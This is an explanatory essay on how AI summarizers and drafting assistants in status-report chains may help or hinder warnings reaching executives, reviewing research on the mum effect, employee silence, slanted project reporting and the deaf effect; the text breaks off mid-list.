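# How AI Summaries Change Whether Bad News Reaches the Top of an Organization

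## Status reports, layers of management and AI summaries

A status report is a regular written account of how a piece of work is going, which the person doing or running the work sends to a superior. It may be a weekly email, a slide with a green, amber or red marker, or a form in project software. Leaders of large organizations cannot watch all the work themselves, so they depend on these reports to learn what is happening below them. Researchers call this flow of information upward communication and have studied it since at least the 1960s.

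A status report is most valuable when it contains bad news, meaning information that a project, product or decision is going worse than superiors believe. If they get it early, they can still postpone, spend more or stop. Bad news often arrives late or not at all, partly because people pass it on less readily than good news (the mum effect) and partly because a report is shortened at every level it passes through.

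People now use language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft, merge and shorten these reports. A summarizer is a language model used to condense one or more reports. It might keep a warning that a hurried or nervous manager would have left out, but it might also lose one that the manager would have kept.

### How a warning travels upward

An invented example will make the route concrete. An engineer is helping to build a new payment system for a large company, and one Friday sends the team lead this note:

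> The payment system will probably go live on 1 March. The failover test failed twice last week and we have not found the cause. If failover failed in use, payments would stop.

Failover is the automatic switch to a backup when the main system breaks down. Engineers test it by breaking the main system on purpose and watching whether the backup takes over. The team lead reads the note along with the rest of the team's notes and writes a report to a programme manager, who oversees several teams whose work has to fit together. The programme manager writes to an executive, who can move the launch date. The team lead and the programme manager are relays. A relay is any person or summarizer that receives a report and passes a version of it upward.

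Neither of them can forward everything. Suppose the executive has seven programme managers, each programme manager has seven team leads, each team lead has seven engineers, and every engineer writes one page a week. That makes 343 pages. If each manager condenses seven incoming pages to one, the executive receives seven pages, or about 2% of what the engineers wrote, even when everyone in the chain is diligent and honest.

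Executives would have little use for the full 343 pages anyway. In *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, Broniatowski (2019) argued that people decide mainly on the gist of what they hear, a simple category such as "safe" or "unsafe". He therefore advised those who brief decision-makers to state the gist outright, take it from experts in the subject, and tie any details to it. He was writing about intelligence analysts, but the advice also suits status reports. In the payment note, the engineer's three sentences could defensibly be reduced to either "on course for 1 March" or "not yet safe to launch", and the relay's choice between them would go a long way towards determining the executive's decision.

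People also lose some parts of a message faster than others when they pass it along. In word-of-mouth experiments by Graeber, of Harvard Business School, people who relayed a forecast lost far more of the information about its reliability than of the forecast itself, so reliable and unreliable forecasts came to influence the final listeners similarly. The loss came from failures of memory rather than deliberate choices about what was worth repeating, and targeted reminders could overcome it. Memory should matter less for a manager writing a status report, who has the original on the screen. But the payment note also combines a forecast (1 March) with information about how far to trust it (the word "probably", two failed tests, no known cause).

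### What a summarizer does with a report

Older summarizing software mostly copied sentences from the source, while a language model writes a new text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next fragment of a word, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. To get a summary, a user, or office software acting for the user, gives the model the reports with an instruction such as "summarize these for the director in 150 words". The model writes the summary fragment by fragment, and each fragment depends on the instruction, the reports and what it has already written. Many current models write working notes first, which may go through the source point by point, but the summary is still newly written.

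This means that selection and wording happen together. Here are two summaries of the engineer's note, both invented and both fifteen words long:

- The payment system will probably go live on 1 March, after failover tests last week.
- Launch is planned for 1 March, but failover failed two tests and nobody knows why.

The version that mentions only "failover tests last week" contains nothing false, so it would do well on faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports a summary's content. An executive who read it would have no reason to ask a question.

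Which of the two comes out depends on things the person asking may never have thought about, such as the length limit and the wording of the instruction. A failed test has no obvious place in a summary of "progress and next steps", but it belongs at the top of a summary of "risks and open problems". The model's training also gives it habits of emphasis and tone that a user cannot infer from the instruction.

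A manager who passes on a report can use information that isn't in it. The programme manager may remember that this engineer hardly ever complains, or that an outage last spring lost the company a customer, and can ring the team lead to ask how bad things are. An AI summarizer has only the text it receives, unless somebody has connected it to mail, chat or project records. But it can process 343 pages without skimming for lack of time, and it won't have to answer the executive's questions about whose fault the delay is.

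### Three places where a summarizer can sit

An AI summarizer can help the author draft a report, merge reports in the middle of the chain, or condense them for the executive at the end. Survey researchers have measured how many people use AI at work much better than where in a reporting chain they use it.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, ran a national online survey of about 5,000 US adults per round. They showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they performed, and which of those generative AI regularly helped with. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because respondents may not count AI features that run unasked inside other software. A smaller July 2026 survey, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks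 to AI*, asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common work tasks. Neither study's headline results cover status reports separately, so the figures below describe related tasks.

**Helping the author draft.** The engineer pastes in test logs and rough notes and asks for a tidy weekly report. This seems to be the most common of the three uses. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that among US businesses whose workers use generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing and 47% for document analysis. Their data come from a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of only about 10%. Bick and colleagues found that 60.7% of workers who prepare research reports use AI for the task.

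The same researchers found a rate of just 6.9% for the task of notifying others of emergencies or problems. That task probably includes a lot of work away from a desk, such as raising an alarm by radio or telephone, and a warning in a status report is usually a sentence inside the routine prose. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that people write their own warnings and leave the routine prose to AI.

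An author who drafts with AI still knows about the failed tests and can put them back if the draft leaves them out. It is less clear how often authors check for such omissions. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey used 66% of AI outputs, across all ten tasks, unchanged or with only minor edits. Those drafts may have been good, and some of the minor edits may have restored missing information.

**Merging reports in the middle.** The summarizer turns the seven team reports into the programme manager's page. The programme manager may check it against the originals or only skim it before sending it on. The nearest survey item is "consolidating information", which 42% of employees who used AI at work at least yearly gave as a use in a 2025 Gallup survey (HR Grapevine, 2025). It was the most common answer, narrowly ahead of generating ideas. In the Epoch AI survey, 5.7% of all respondents had handed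 AI most or all of some document reading that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. That share is small, but in these cases AI has taken over from a human reader.

Some companies want to remove managers altogether. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and the venture capitalist Roelof Botha argued in a 2026 essay that management layers exist to "route information, precompute decisions, and maintain alignment across a complex organization" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). "Hierarchy and middle management impede information flow," they wrote. They dismissed firms that only give every employee an AI assistant, which in their view leaves the old structure in place. Block had cut about 4,000 jobs, some 40% of its workforce, that February, and Payments Dive described the plan as an attempt to eliminate middle management.

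Their complaint is mainly about speed rather than lost information. Removing managers does not remove the need to condense reports, because the executive has no more time to read than before. In the company with 343 engineers, a summarizer that replaced both layers of managers would still have to deliver about seven pages. The warning would be summarized once instead of twice, but that one summary would have to leave out 98% of the text. The executive would also have nobody between them and the engineers to ask.

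**Condensing for the executive.** Here the executive receives the reports as they were written and asks an AI to summarize them. Office software makes this easy. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a field experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, gives summarizing emails as an example of what workers could now do inside programs they already used. The people who wrote the reports may never learn that the executive read a summary instead. The programme manager could describe the failed tests plainly in the second paragraph and reasonably believe that the executive had seen the description.

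The two surveys disagree on how common AI-assisted reading is. Bick and colleagues found that 61.3% of workers who read documents for technical information use AI to do so, the highest rate of any task they measured, while Epoch AI found 39% for reading work documents. The questions and samples differ. Bick and colleagues asked only people in occupations where this is one of the ten main tasks, and drew them from a commercial online panel. Epoch AI used a panel recruited by sampling postal addresses. Epoch AI's figure is probably the better guide to managers in general. The rate for chief executives may be much higher, since 79.7% of the chief executives Bick and colleagues surveyed use generative AI at work, although that figure covers every kind of use and may be based on a small number of executives.

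Even at the lower figure, a chain of several people will often include someone who uses AI to read documents. If the team lead, the programme manager and the executive each had an independent 39% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.61³, or about 77%. This estimate is rough because people in one company tend to adopt the same tools, which would lower it, and because someone who sometimes uses AI for reading does not use it on every report.

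Employers have also begun to use AI to read workplace messages without waiting for a report. *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) describes tools that track a team's mood from its Slack channels and email. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, told Green that this data can identify patterns but cannot explain them. Such a tool might find the failed tests in the engineers' chat even if no one reported them, though the published examples concern morale and staff turnover, not engineering problems.

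### Four points where the warning can disappear

Between the engineer's discovery and the executive's decision, the warning about the payment system can go missing in four ways.

1. It is never written. The engineer decides to wait for one more test and sends a note that gives only the launch date. This is withholding.
2. Somebody softens it, which means reporting it in a form that makes it seem smaller, less certain or less urgent than the writer believes it is. The team lead, who knows perfectly well that the cause is a mystery, writes "some failover issues, team investigating".
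3. A summary drops it or dulls it. The programme manager's page, or the executive's five-line digest, has room for the launch date and not for the tests, or it keeps the tests and loses the sentence about payments stopping.
4. The executive ignores it on arrival. The full warning reaches the person who can act, who reads it and launches on 1 March regardless. Researchers call this the deaf effect.

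Softening and dulling can produce identical wording, but the person who softens a report knows the news is worse than the wording suggests. A manager who shades the truth therefore needs a different remedy from a summary that was too short to convey the problem fully.

A summarizer could affect all four, and it is not obvious in any of them whether it would help or hurt. A drafting assistant that prompts the engineer with "are there any open risks?" might draw out a warning the engineer was about to keep back, but if asked to make a note sound professional, it might turn two failed tests into "ongoing validation". A summarizer in the programme manager's place has no launch bonus to protect, but it also has no memory of last spring's outage. At the top, a short digest might make the executive more likely to read the warning, or might present it so blandly that it is easy to ignore.

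People already lose many warnings as they pass reports up the chain, so a language model that does part of the summarizing and drops some warnings doesn't necessarily make matters worse. Its effect depends on whether the executive receives and acts on more or fewer of the warnings engineers could have sent than in the same chain without the model.

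## Why people keep bad news from their superiors

An engineer who knows that failover failed twice but writes only "launch 1 March" is withholding bad news. Writing "some failover issues" would soften it, and writing "failover passed" would be a lie, because the engineer believes it is false. An engineer who never ran the test has no result to withhold. These distinctions are not always clear, because "everything is on track" doesn't mention failover but is still close to a lie if its writer expects the launch to fail.

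A programme manager who reads "launch 1 March" cannot tell whether the author withheld something or had nothing to report. Encouraging people to speak up helps only in the first case, and it does little for someone who has seen the facts and does not regard them as bad. In three studies, Kennedy and Anderson found that people in high positions objected less to unethical practices because they identified more strongly with the organization and so saw the practices as more ethical (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt study finds that as leaders gain power, dissent against unethical behavior declines*, 2017). The studies were about ethics, but a programme manager who has defended 1 March in a dozen meetings might similarly see two failed tests as minor early problems.

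### Experiments on passing on bad news

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect in 1970. Their participants believed they had come to compare deodorants. While each one worked, an experimenter came in and said that another participant, Glenn Lester, should call home at once for some very good news or, in the other version, some very bad news. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing Lester came in.

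Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984), in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*, report that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also said that it was good. When it was bad, only 26% said so, even though Lester asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Those percentages work out to about 14 of 17 people and 5 of 19. *The MUM Effect*, by the consultancy The Decision Lab, adds that both groups felt equally responsible for passing the message on.

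Most participants in the bad-news group left out the most important part of the message. An office equivalent is asking "Have you got ten minutes to talk about failover?", which a busy team lead can put off. These participants had not caused the trouble, did not know Lester and had no career at stake, so people can hold back bad news even when the recipient is not their boss.

People seem reluctant to share bad news only when it concerns the person they are telling. In a 1972 experiment that Head and colleagues also describe, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee seated each participant in a waiting room with two people who were in on the experiment, one of whom was expecting news. Both left the room, a call came with the news, and one of them returned. When the person expecting the news returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other person returned, 85%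 of participants said that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. This may be how a whole team can know that a project is failing while the person who owns it does not.

O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for its intended recipient, and the news was either important or unimportant. Finders returned fewer of the bad-news cards, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. This is a problem for organizations because the warnings an executive most needs are important ones. Fear of an angry reaction is unlikely to fully explain the effect, since the finders would never meet the recipient.

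### Blame, discomfort or kindness

Psychologists have offered three main explanations. Messengers may fear that the recipient will blame or dislike them. They may find the task itself unpleasant, because they feel guilty or have to act sombre. Or they may want to spare the recipient. The remedy depends on the explanation, since hiding the writer's name should help people who fear blame but do much less for people who hate to cause distress.

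The best-known evidence that people delay bad news for fear of making a bad impression comes from an experiment by Bond and Anderson, summarized by The Decision Lab. Participants had to give the results of a test to the person who had taken it. Those who thought the test-taker was watching them through a two-way mirror took much longer to deliver bad results than good ones. Those who thought they were out of sight delivered both equally quickly.

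In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, Dibble (2008) reasoned that people might worry about appearances with strangers and about feelings with friends. In sessions with 165 participants, one person gave another a high or low score on a fake test. Participants took longer to deliver low scores, and the delay did not differ between friends and strangers. Those who delivered a low score also questioned whether the test was valid, but nobody who delivered a high score did. A similar objection in organizations is that a failed test "isn't representative of live conditions." In a further experiment with 114 participants, Dibble added a middling score, and reluctance rose steadily from good news through neutral to bad. People seem to hurry good news as well as delay bad news.

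A later experiment, reported in *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017), compared the explanations. Dibble asked 360 students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score. The friend needed 75% to graduate on time and had missed the class where the professor handed back the papers. Some students were told that the friend had passed and others that the friend had failed. The friend then asked about the result face to face, by text message or by email. Dibble analysed the answers of the 309 students who correctly remembered which channel the friend had used.

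Reluctance averaged 5.44 for bad news and 2.27 for good news on a scale from 1 to 7. It did not differ detectably by channel, averaging 3.87 in person, 3.96 by text and 3.55 by email. The channel also did not change how likely the students thought they were to tell the friend. Dibble then estimated how strongly each fear was associated with reluctance, controlling for the others. The coefficient was 0.79 for fear of distressing the friend and 0.12 for fear of blame, while fear of looking bad had no reliable association with reluctance.

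The students were just as unwilling to give the news by text or email, where they wouldn't see their friend's face, which is a reason to doubt that a new medium will remove the reluctance. But they were only imagining the situation, and the bad news was a friend's failed exam, for which the friend could hardly blame them. The friend also chose the channel and asked a direct question, whereas a weekly report rarely answers one.

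By contrast, Sussman and Sproull found in 1999 that people delivered bad news more thoroughly and with less distortion by email. Dibble thinks the two findings may be compatible, because people may write plainly by email about the news they decide to share but still be reluctant enough to withhold other bad news. If so, a new medium could lead people to soften bad news less without leading them to withhold less. However, an AI drafting assistant is a new recipient of the news as well as a new channel, and Dibble's experiment only gives evidence about the channel.

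### When the recipient is the boss

An engineer who upsets a superior risks the relationship, as with a friend, and may also risk their income. In *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*, Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012) used the term "hierarchical mum effect" for the way a chain of command constrains information flowing upward. They argued that it takes two forms, silence and equivocation, which correspond to withholding and softening bad news.

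Their reasoning starts from the employment contract. People who take a job expect instructions and criticism from above, so these do little damage to their self-respect. Supervisors don't have the same expectation of criticism from below, so the same remark threatens their standing more than it would a subordinate's. Subordinates know this and protect the supervisor's image as well as their own. They also benefit from doing so. Bisel and colleagues cite research in which subordinates who deferred to and agreed with their supervisors got better ratings and, in turn, tended to get more pay and more chances of promotion.

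They expected people to withhold more bad news when the gap in rank was wider and the working relationship cooler. They expected anonymous channels to reduce this if executives used them often and took them seriously. They offered these as propositions for others to test. If the one about rank is right, it could be a problem for companies that plan to remove middle managers and let AI carry information to the top. Engineers who report straight to an executive have fewer people to pass a warning through, but the gap in rank is wider. Fewer warnings might get lost on the way, but engineers might also send fewer, unless the flatter structure made the executive seem closer.

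Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021), in *Can we talk?*, surveyed employees of a large healthcare organization over three weeks. Employees who had a good relationship with their manager tended to feel more empowered, and those who felt empowered withheld less bad news. The link was stronger where people were less preoccupied with the bottom line. The researchers defined the hierarchical mum effect to include telling a superior about a problem while leaving out "the dirty details", so their result covers softening as well as withholding. The survey can't show whether empowerment makes people talk or whether managers empower the people who talk to them. Morrison, See and Pan partly addressed this by combining a laboratory experiment with two surveys, one of them of healthcare workers. According to NYU Stern's summary, feeling that they had little power led people in all three studies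 to stay silent, but less so when their supervisor was open to input.

### What employees leave unsaid

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken of New York University call the wider pattern "organizational silence", in which employees come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they cite a 1991 *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

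For a closer look, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss although they thought it important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Most interviewees named more than one thing they could not discuss:

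| Topic | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Performance or competence of a colleague or boss | 37.5% |
| Problems with the organization's processes or performance | 35% |
| Pay | 27.5% |
| Disagreement with policies or decisions | 22.5% |
| Their own career | 20% |
| Ethics or fairness | 20% |
| Harassment or abuse | 17.5% |
| Conflict with co-workers | 15% |

The row on processes and performance is the closest to a status report. One man at a non-profit told the interviewers, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

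The 85% is the share of interviewees who had stayed silent at least once, in jobs that had lasted four years on average, not the share of warnings that go missing. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who volunteered for a study about speaking up. Most of those who felt free to raise only some matters said they could discuss specific tasks and projects but had trouble raising more general questions about the organization. A failed test on a named project may therefore be among the easier things to report, at least until it raises the question of whose plan was unrealistic.

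Their reasons differed in emphasis from those Dibble's students gave about a friend. Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damage to a working relationship, 25% thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment. Fewer, 20%, were concerned about harm to somebody else. Fear of blame looks much more important between a subordinate and a boss than between friends, where it barely counted.

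The belief that speaking up is futile deserves more attention than it usually gets, because making people feel safe does not change it. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article in the newsletter Some Selected Stories, reports that a quarter of respondents had kept quiet about routine problems or possible improvements because they thought raising them would be a waste of time. Around 20% had withheld even small day-to-day suggestions out of fear.

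Many people hold these expectations without ever having tested them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, interviewed employees of a large corporation and then ran surveys to see how common their beliefs were. They found a set of taken-for-granted rules about when speaking up is risky or out of place, and the rules helped to explain silence beyond what other known factors explained. A reader's notes on the blog From the pages, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), list five:

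- The boss will take criticism of a piece of work personally, because the boss identifies with it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences.

The rule about solid data is especially harmful to early warnings. The engineer on the payment system has seen two test failures and doesn't know the cause. Someone who believes a problem needs an explanation before it is reported to superiors will run a third test and then a fourth, and the note will go out when there is less time left to move the date. The rule about embarrassment has the strongest effect in a merged report that several teams read, because one team's bad news reaches its manager's peers.

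### What a summarizer cannot recover

A summarizer can only pass on warnings that someone has written down. If engineers write down six of every ten warnings they could give, at most six can reach the top, even if nothing is lost along the way. Putting a better summarizer in the programme manager's place can only bring the number closer to six. Raising that limit requires a change at the start of the chain, such as a drafting assistant that asks engineers about open risks.

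An AI summarizer can bring up a problem that nobody has reported if equipment has recorded it and the summarizer can read the record. Suppose the engineer's note contains only the launch date, but the test system has automatically logged both runs as failed, with the time and test name for each. A summarizer that reads only notes will miss the failures. One with access to the log could include them in the executive's summary without anyone needing the courage to report them. It still can't include a problem that neither a person nor a machine has recorded somewhere it can read. A programme manager could check the log too, but one with seven teams seldom has the time.

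The engineer's original note included the facts that nobody knew the cause and that payments would stop if failover failed in use, but a log of test results contains neither. In a large project, the log may also hold hundreds of failures a week, all in the same format and many of them from faulty tests or half-finished changes. A strong current model with access to the code might work out that this failure would stop payments and that nobody has fixed it, but it would have to do so without the engineer's judgement of how worrying the failure is.

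Much of what employees leave unsaid never appears in a log. No system records that a senior colleague lacks the skills for his job. A gap in a research process is usually a step that nobody took, and a test that nobody ran leaves no failure to record. Logs are best at catching technical faults that somebody has already looked for, and Milliken's interviewees found specific project matters comparatively easy to raise anyway.

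Team chat might give AI summaries some of the bad news that people don't report to their superiors. Of the 34 interviewees who had stayed silent, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it. Those colleagues presumably talked to one another, as the participants in the 1972 waiting room talked to the bystander, and today some of that talk is in writing, where a summarizer could read it. But people speak freely to bystanders because the person concerned is not listening. Engineers who learn that the chat feeds the executive's digest may start to treat it as a status report and talk frankly only in person.

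## How managers soften the status reports they pass up

The team lead who receives the engineer's note about the payment system has to write to the programme manager. Leaving out the two failed tests would be risky, because the programme manager may hear about them from someone else. It is safer to mention them in words that worry nobody.

Two softened versions of the note, both invented, might look like this:

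> The payment system is heading for 1 March. Testing has thrown up some failover issues, which the team is working through.

> Payment system: AMBER. Launch date 1 March. Testing 92% complete. Appendix C lists open items.

A team lead may soften a status report by describing two unexplained failures as "some failover issues" and cutting the sentence about payments stopping. If the report has an appendix, it may include everything, but with both failed runs and the unknown cause recorded around row 14 of a table that the programme manager never opens. The team lead may also soften the colour rating. Many organizations mark a project green when it is on plan, amber when it needs attention and red when it needs help from above. A team lead may think that a system that might stop taking payments is red, but mark it amber.

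Dates are easy to soften because they look like facts. The engineer wrote "probably", and both versions drop the word. If the tests keep failing, the team lead may report that the launch "has moved to 15 March". The team lead then admits a delay but presents the new date as settled, although nobody can say how long the repair will take until somebody finds the cause.

A team lead who thinks the failures are trivial is not softening the report, even if it is misleading. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) uses this distinction in a probabilistic model. It calls misjudging a project's status "error", slanting the status one perceives "bias", and the two combined "distortion". Error and bias can add up, as when a manager mistakes a red project for an amber one, then reports it one colour better, as green. In the model, the gap between true and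 reported status could become very large, and its size depended heavily on the amount of bias. Better judgment by managers would therefore remove only part of the problem.

### How often managers slant their reports

Software project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and lean towards good news more than twice as often as towards bad, according to a much-quoted figure in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an *MIT Sloan Management Review* article by Mark Keil, Jeff Smith, Charalambos Iacovou and Ronald Thompson. They wrote that they had "reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers", which sounds as though they had compared old reports with what happened on the projects.

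The original study is *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* by Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007). The four researchers describe its basis rather differently in a longer paper, *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014). They say there that the work grew out of a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, that the percentages concern high-risk IT projects, and that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown. The 60% is therefore a modelled estimate that draws on practitioners' opinions, not a count of reports that turned out to be false.

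Kelly, in *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, repeated the figure to readers of a software blog without these qualifications and praised the article as "research not conjecture". Forecasts in Graeber's word-of-mouth experiments likewise survived retelling better than information about their reliability.

Even as a rough guess, the figure helps show how slanted reports distort a colour-coded status page. Suppose a company has 100 projects, of which 70 are truly green, 20 amber and 10 red. Managers judge every project correctly, but they report 40% of each group as one colour better than it is, 20% as one colour worse and the rest accurately, except that nothing can be better than green or worse than red. The executive will see 64 greens, 26 ambers and 10 reds. The number of reds is correct, but four of those ten projects are really amber, and four truly red projects are reported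 as amber. Of the 26 ambers, 14 are really green.

Managers might exaggerate trouble to win time or money, or to look good when the project recovers. In the *MIT Sloan* article, the researchers suggest that the most accurate reports come from pessimists, because their pessimism offsets their mistakes in assessing the project.

### Which managers soften, and for whom

In a study published in 2009, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers to learn which features of a manager's relationship with the executive above them predicted slanted reporting. The executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive, and the quality of the executive's communication had a direct influence. The executive's knowledge of software development and the executive's organizational affiliation relative to the manager's had only an indirect influence.

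*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* found that managers slanted their reports towards optimism when the executive had more power over their careers. They misreported more when they trusted the executive less, and employees were more truthful when they thought their superiors were candid with them. In another study it draws on, project managers said they would be less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed. One interviewee thought that reporting bad news about such a project would probably be "career suicide". Companies often appoint a powerful sponsor to win a project money and attention, but this may also make the project's reports less reliable.

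The 2009 survey also found that projects with better reporting performed better, and that optimistic slanting lowered the quality of reporting. Good performance could instead lead to better reporting, since the manager of a project that is going well has little to hide. For *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, Iacovou, Smith and Thompson separately surveyed people who send status reports and people who receive them. Both groups associated better reporting with better outcomes for the task and for the people involved, and the recipients also associated it with better outcomes for the organization. This makes it less likely that the link comes only from senders rating their own work too favorably, but it doesn't settle the direction of causation, because recipients may remember the reports on a successful project as better than they were.

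Softening seems to be most common where it could do the most damage. Thompson, Iacovou and Smith (2009), in *Biased project status reports*, surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems for government agencies. The respondents were more likely to slant their reports on projects that were large or important, or that had few controls. Managers of small, routine projects have less reason to fear an honest report.

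Personality and timing also matter. The *MIT Sloan* article summarizes a survey of about 250 members of state government project teams, in which people who liked taking risks or had high career ambitions were more likely to misreport. So were government workers in units where colleagues mostly looked after themselves, compared with those in units that kept strictly to rules and professional codes. In another of the studies, employees were less likely to report a potential problem if they thought it was their own responsibility or there was still time to fix it. An auditor described the reasoning to Keil and colleagues as "I can overcome this problem, so I won't report it this month". The team lead therefore has the best excuse for waiting in January, when the executive could still move the launch cheaply.

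Nearly all of these findings rest on what people said about their own reporting, or on what they said they would do in an imagined case. People may understate how often they shade the truth, or not notice that they do it. All 14 studies behind the *MIT Sloan* article concerned IT and software projects, as the insurance trade publication Carrier Management pointed out, and at least one of the article's four authors took part in each. Magazinius (2011) provides some independent support. It used a questionnaire answered by 48 software practitioners at eight companies, and confirmed that people distort estimates of cost and effort on purpose. But an estimate is a forecast that people bargain over before the work begins, so distorting one is similar to softening a status report but not the same. It is still unclear whether hospital managers or sales directors soften their reports as much as software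 managers do.

### Staying off the record

The surveys link softening to power and mistrust, and fieldwork inside companies suggests why managers would rather mention bad news vaguely than put it plainly in writing. In the 1980s, the sociologist Robert Jackall studied upper-middle managers, mainly at a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm. His book *Moral mazes* (1988) describes superiors who push details down to their subordinates, which spares them "guilty knowledge". For example, a boss asks for a subordinate's best thinking on a problem and responds to each attempt by saying the subordinate can do better. Eventually the subordinate works out every detail of the solution the boss wanted all along, and the boss does not know what harm it will involve.

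In such a company, a plain written warning tells the boss what the boss has taken care not to know. It can also hurt the person who writes it. Jackall (2009) observes in *Moral Mazes Redux* that few bureaucracies formally track who made which mistake. Managers on their way up can leave a job before its problems surface, and whoever is there at the time takes the blame. A red status with a name and a date on it creates a record that ties the writer to the problem before anyone has decided whose fault it is.

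A softened report is safer for managers than a clear written warning. A manager who gave a clear warning can later say "I told you in January", but doing so accuses someone more senior, and the manager may lose the job even after winning the argument. If a launch fails after a softened report, the team lead who wrote "some failover issues" can say that the report mentioned failover, and the programme manager can say that nothing in it sounded alarming.

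Jackall's evidence is old and comes from a handful of firms. Another 36 corporations denied him full access, and the firms that let him in may differ from those that did not. But more recent interviews contain similar stories. One interviewee in the *MIT Sloan* article, who had written many reports and escalated problems as far as possible, said it ended with a lunch, some thanks and the loss of their job.

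### When accurate news changes nothing

Even if neither the team lead nor the programme manager softens the report, and the executive reads that failover failed twice and that payments could stop, the launch may still go ahead on 1 March. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, studied this reaction, called the deaf effect, in three laboratory experiments and a case study. Decision-makers tended to judge bad news irrelevant, and to ignore or overrule it, when they did not find the person reporting it credible and thought the risk of failure was low. The effect was made more common by a highly political environment and by an illusion of control, the belief that one can steer events outside one's power.

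In a laboratory experiment, Lee, Cuellar and colleagues found that people ignored bad news from someone whose role did not include reporting it (*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, 2014). The reporter's role influenced their response by changing how relevant the message seemed and how risky the project seemed. Men saw less risk than women did and were more likely to ignore the warning.

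By this account, an engineer is badly placed to warn executives, because doing so isn't part of the job and the executive may never have met the engineer who wrote the note. Warning executives is part of an auditor's job, but many of those interviewed for the studies behind the *MIT Sloan* article said that executives played down the problems they raised or ignored their reports.

Softening probably makes the deaf effect worse, although none of these experiments tested the two together. Executives judge a project's risk largely from earlier reports. After three months of green markers, a sudden red one looks like an overreaction by one nervous person, and people are more likely to dismiss a warning when they think the risk is low. Managers who soften their reports can also lose credibility. A member of a state oversight board told Keil and colleagues about project managers who kept saying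 they were a month away from the solution, until the board member stopped believing them.

Even when the facts are complete, their wording affects what the recipient does. Heng, Tan and Wei (2003), in *Willingness to Continue with Software Projects*, asked participants to imagine running the development of a software product that a consultant expected to win half of its market. Midway through, the consultant revised the forecast to either 75% or 25%. Some participants read the share the product would capture, and others read the same forecast as the share it would fail to capture. Among participants who felt highly accountable for the project, both the forecast and the wording influenced willingness to continue. Among those who felt less accountable, the effect of the wording depended on which forecast they received.

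The experiment used market forecasts and an imaginary product, so it is poor evidence for the size of any effect on a real launch decision. It does suggest that an executive, even one who started the project and feels responsible for it, could decide differently after reading "two failover tests failed" than after reading "38 of 40 tests passed".

The launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, shows that bad news can arrive early and still not prevent the damage. According to press reports that the *MIT Sloan* article cites, outside consultants gave a clear warning in late March 2013, and some senior White House officials were briefed on it in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was told as late as September that the project was on track. The site opened on 1 October and barely worked for weeks. This is not a clean example of the deaf effect, because officials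 may have tried to act on the warning and failed.

### Auditors and the cycle of distrust

An obvious remedy for softened reports is to have someone check them. Keil and colleagues studied a US state that did this. Its IT oversight board rated large projects green, yellow or red every month and could stop their funding by withdrawing its certification. The researchers conducted 118 interviews with 95 people, most of them connected with nine projects in six agencies, and found some misreporting on eight of the nine.

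On five projects, they saw a full round of what they call a self-reinforcing cycle of distrust. Project teams felt that the board's questions were unfair or unhelpful and began to report defensively. The auditors took the defensiveness for deception or incompetence and asked more questions, which made the teams feel even more persecuted.

In one case, auditors asked a project manager whether there was a schedule for which counties would get a new system next. The team knew the order of the counties but had not set dates, so the manager, who had decided to answer only the exact question, said no. The state's chief technology officer soon called the agency, whose head complained that the team did not even have a schedule. Everyone had acted reasonably from their own point of view, but the board ended up knowing less than if nobody had asked.

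The teams' tactics are a catalogue of softening, and some go well beyond it:

- One supervisor knew that staff could not finish their training before the deadline. The monthly reports contained the figures that proved it, "in black and white", but the supervisor had not marked the matter as a risk.
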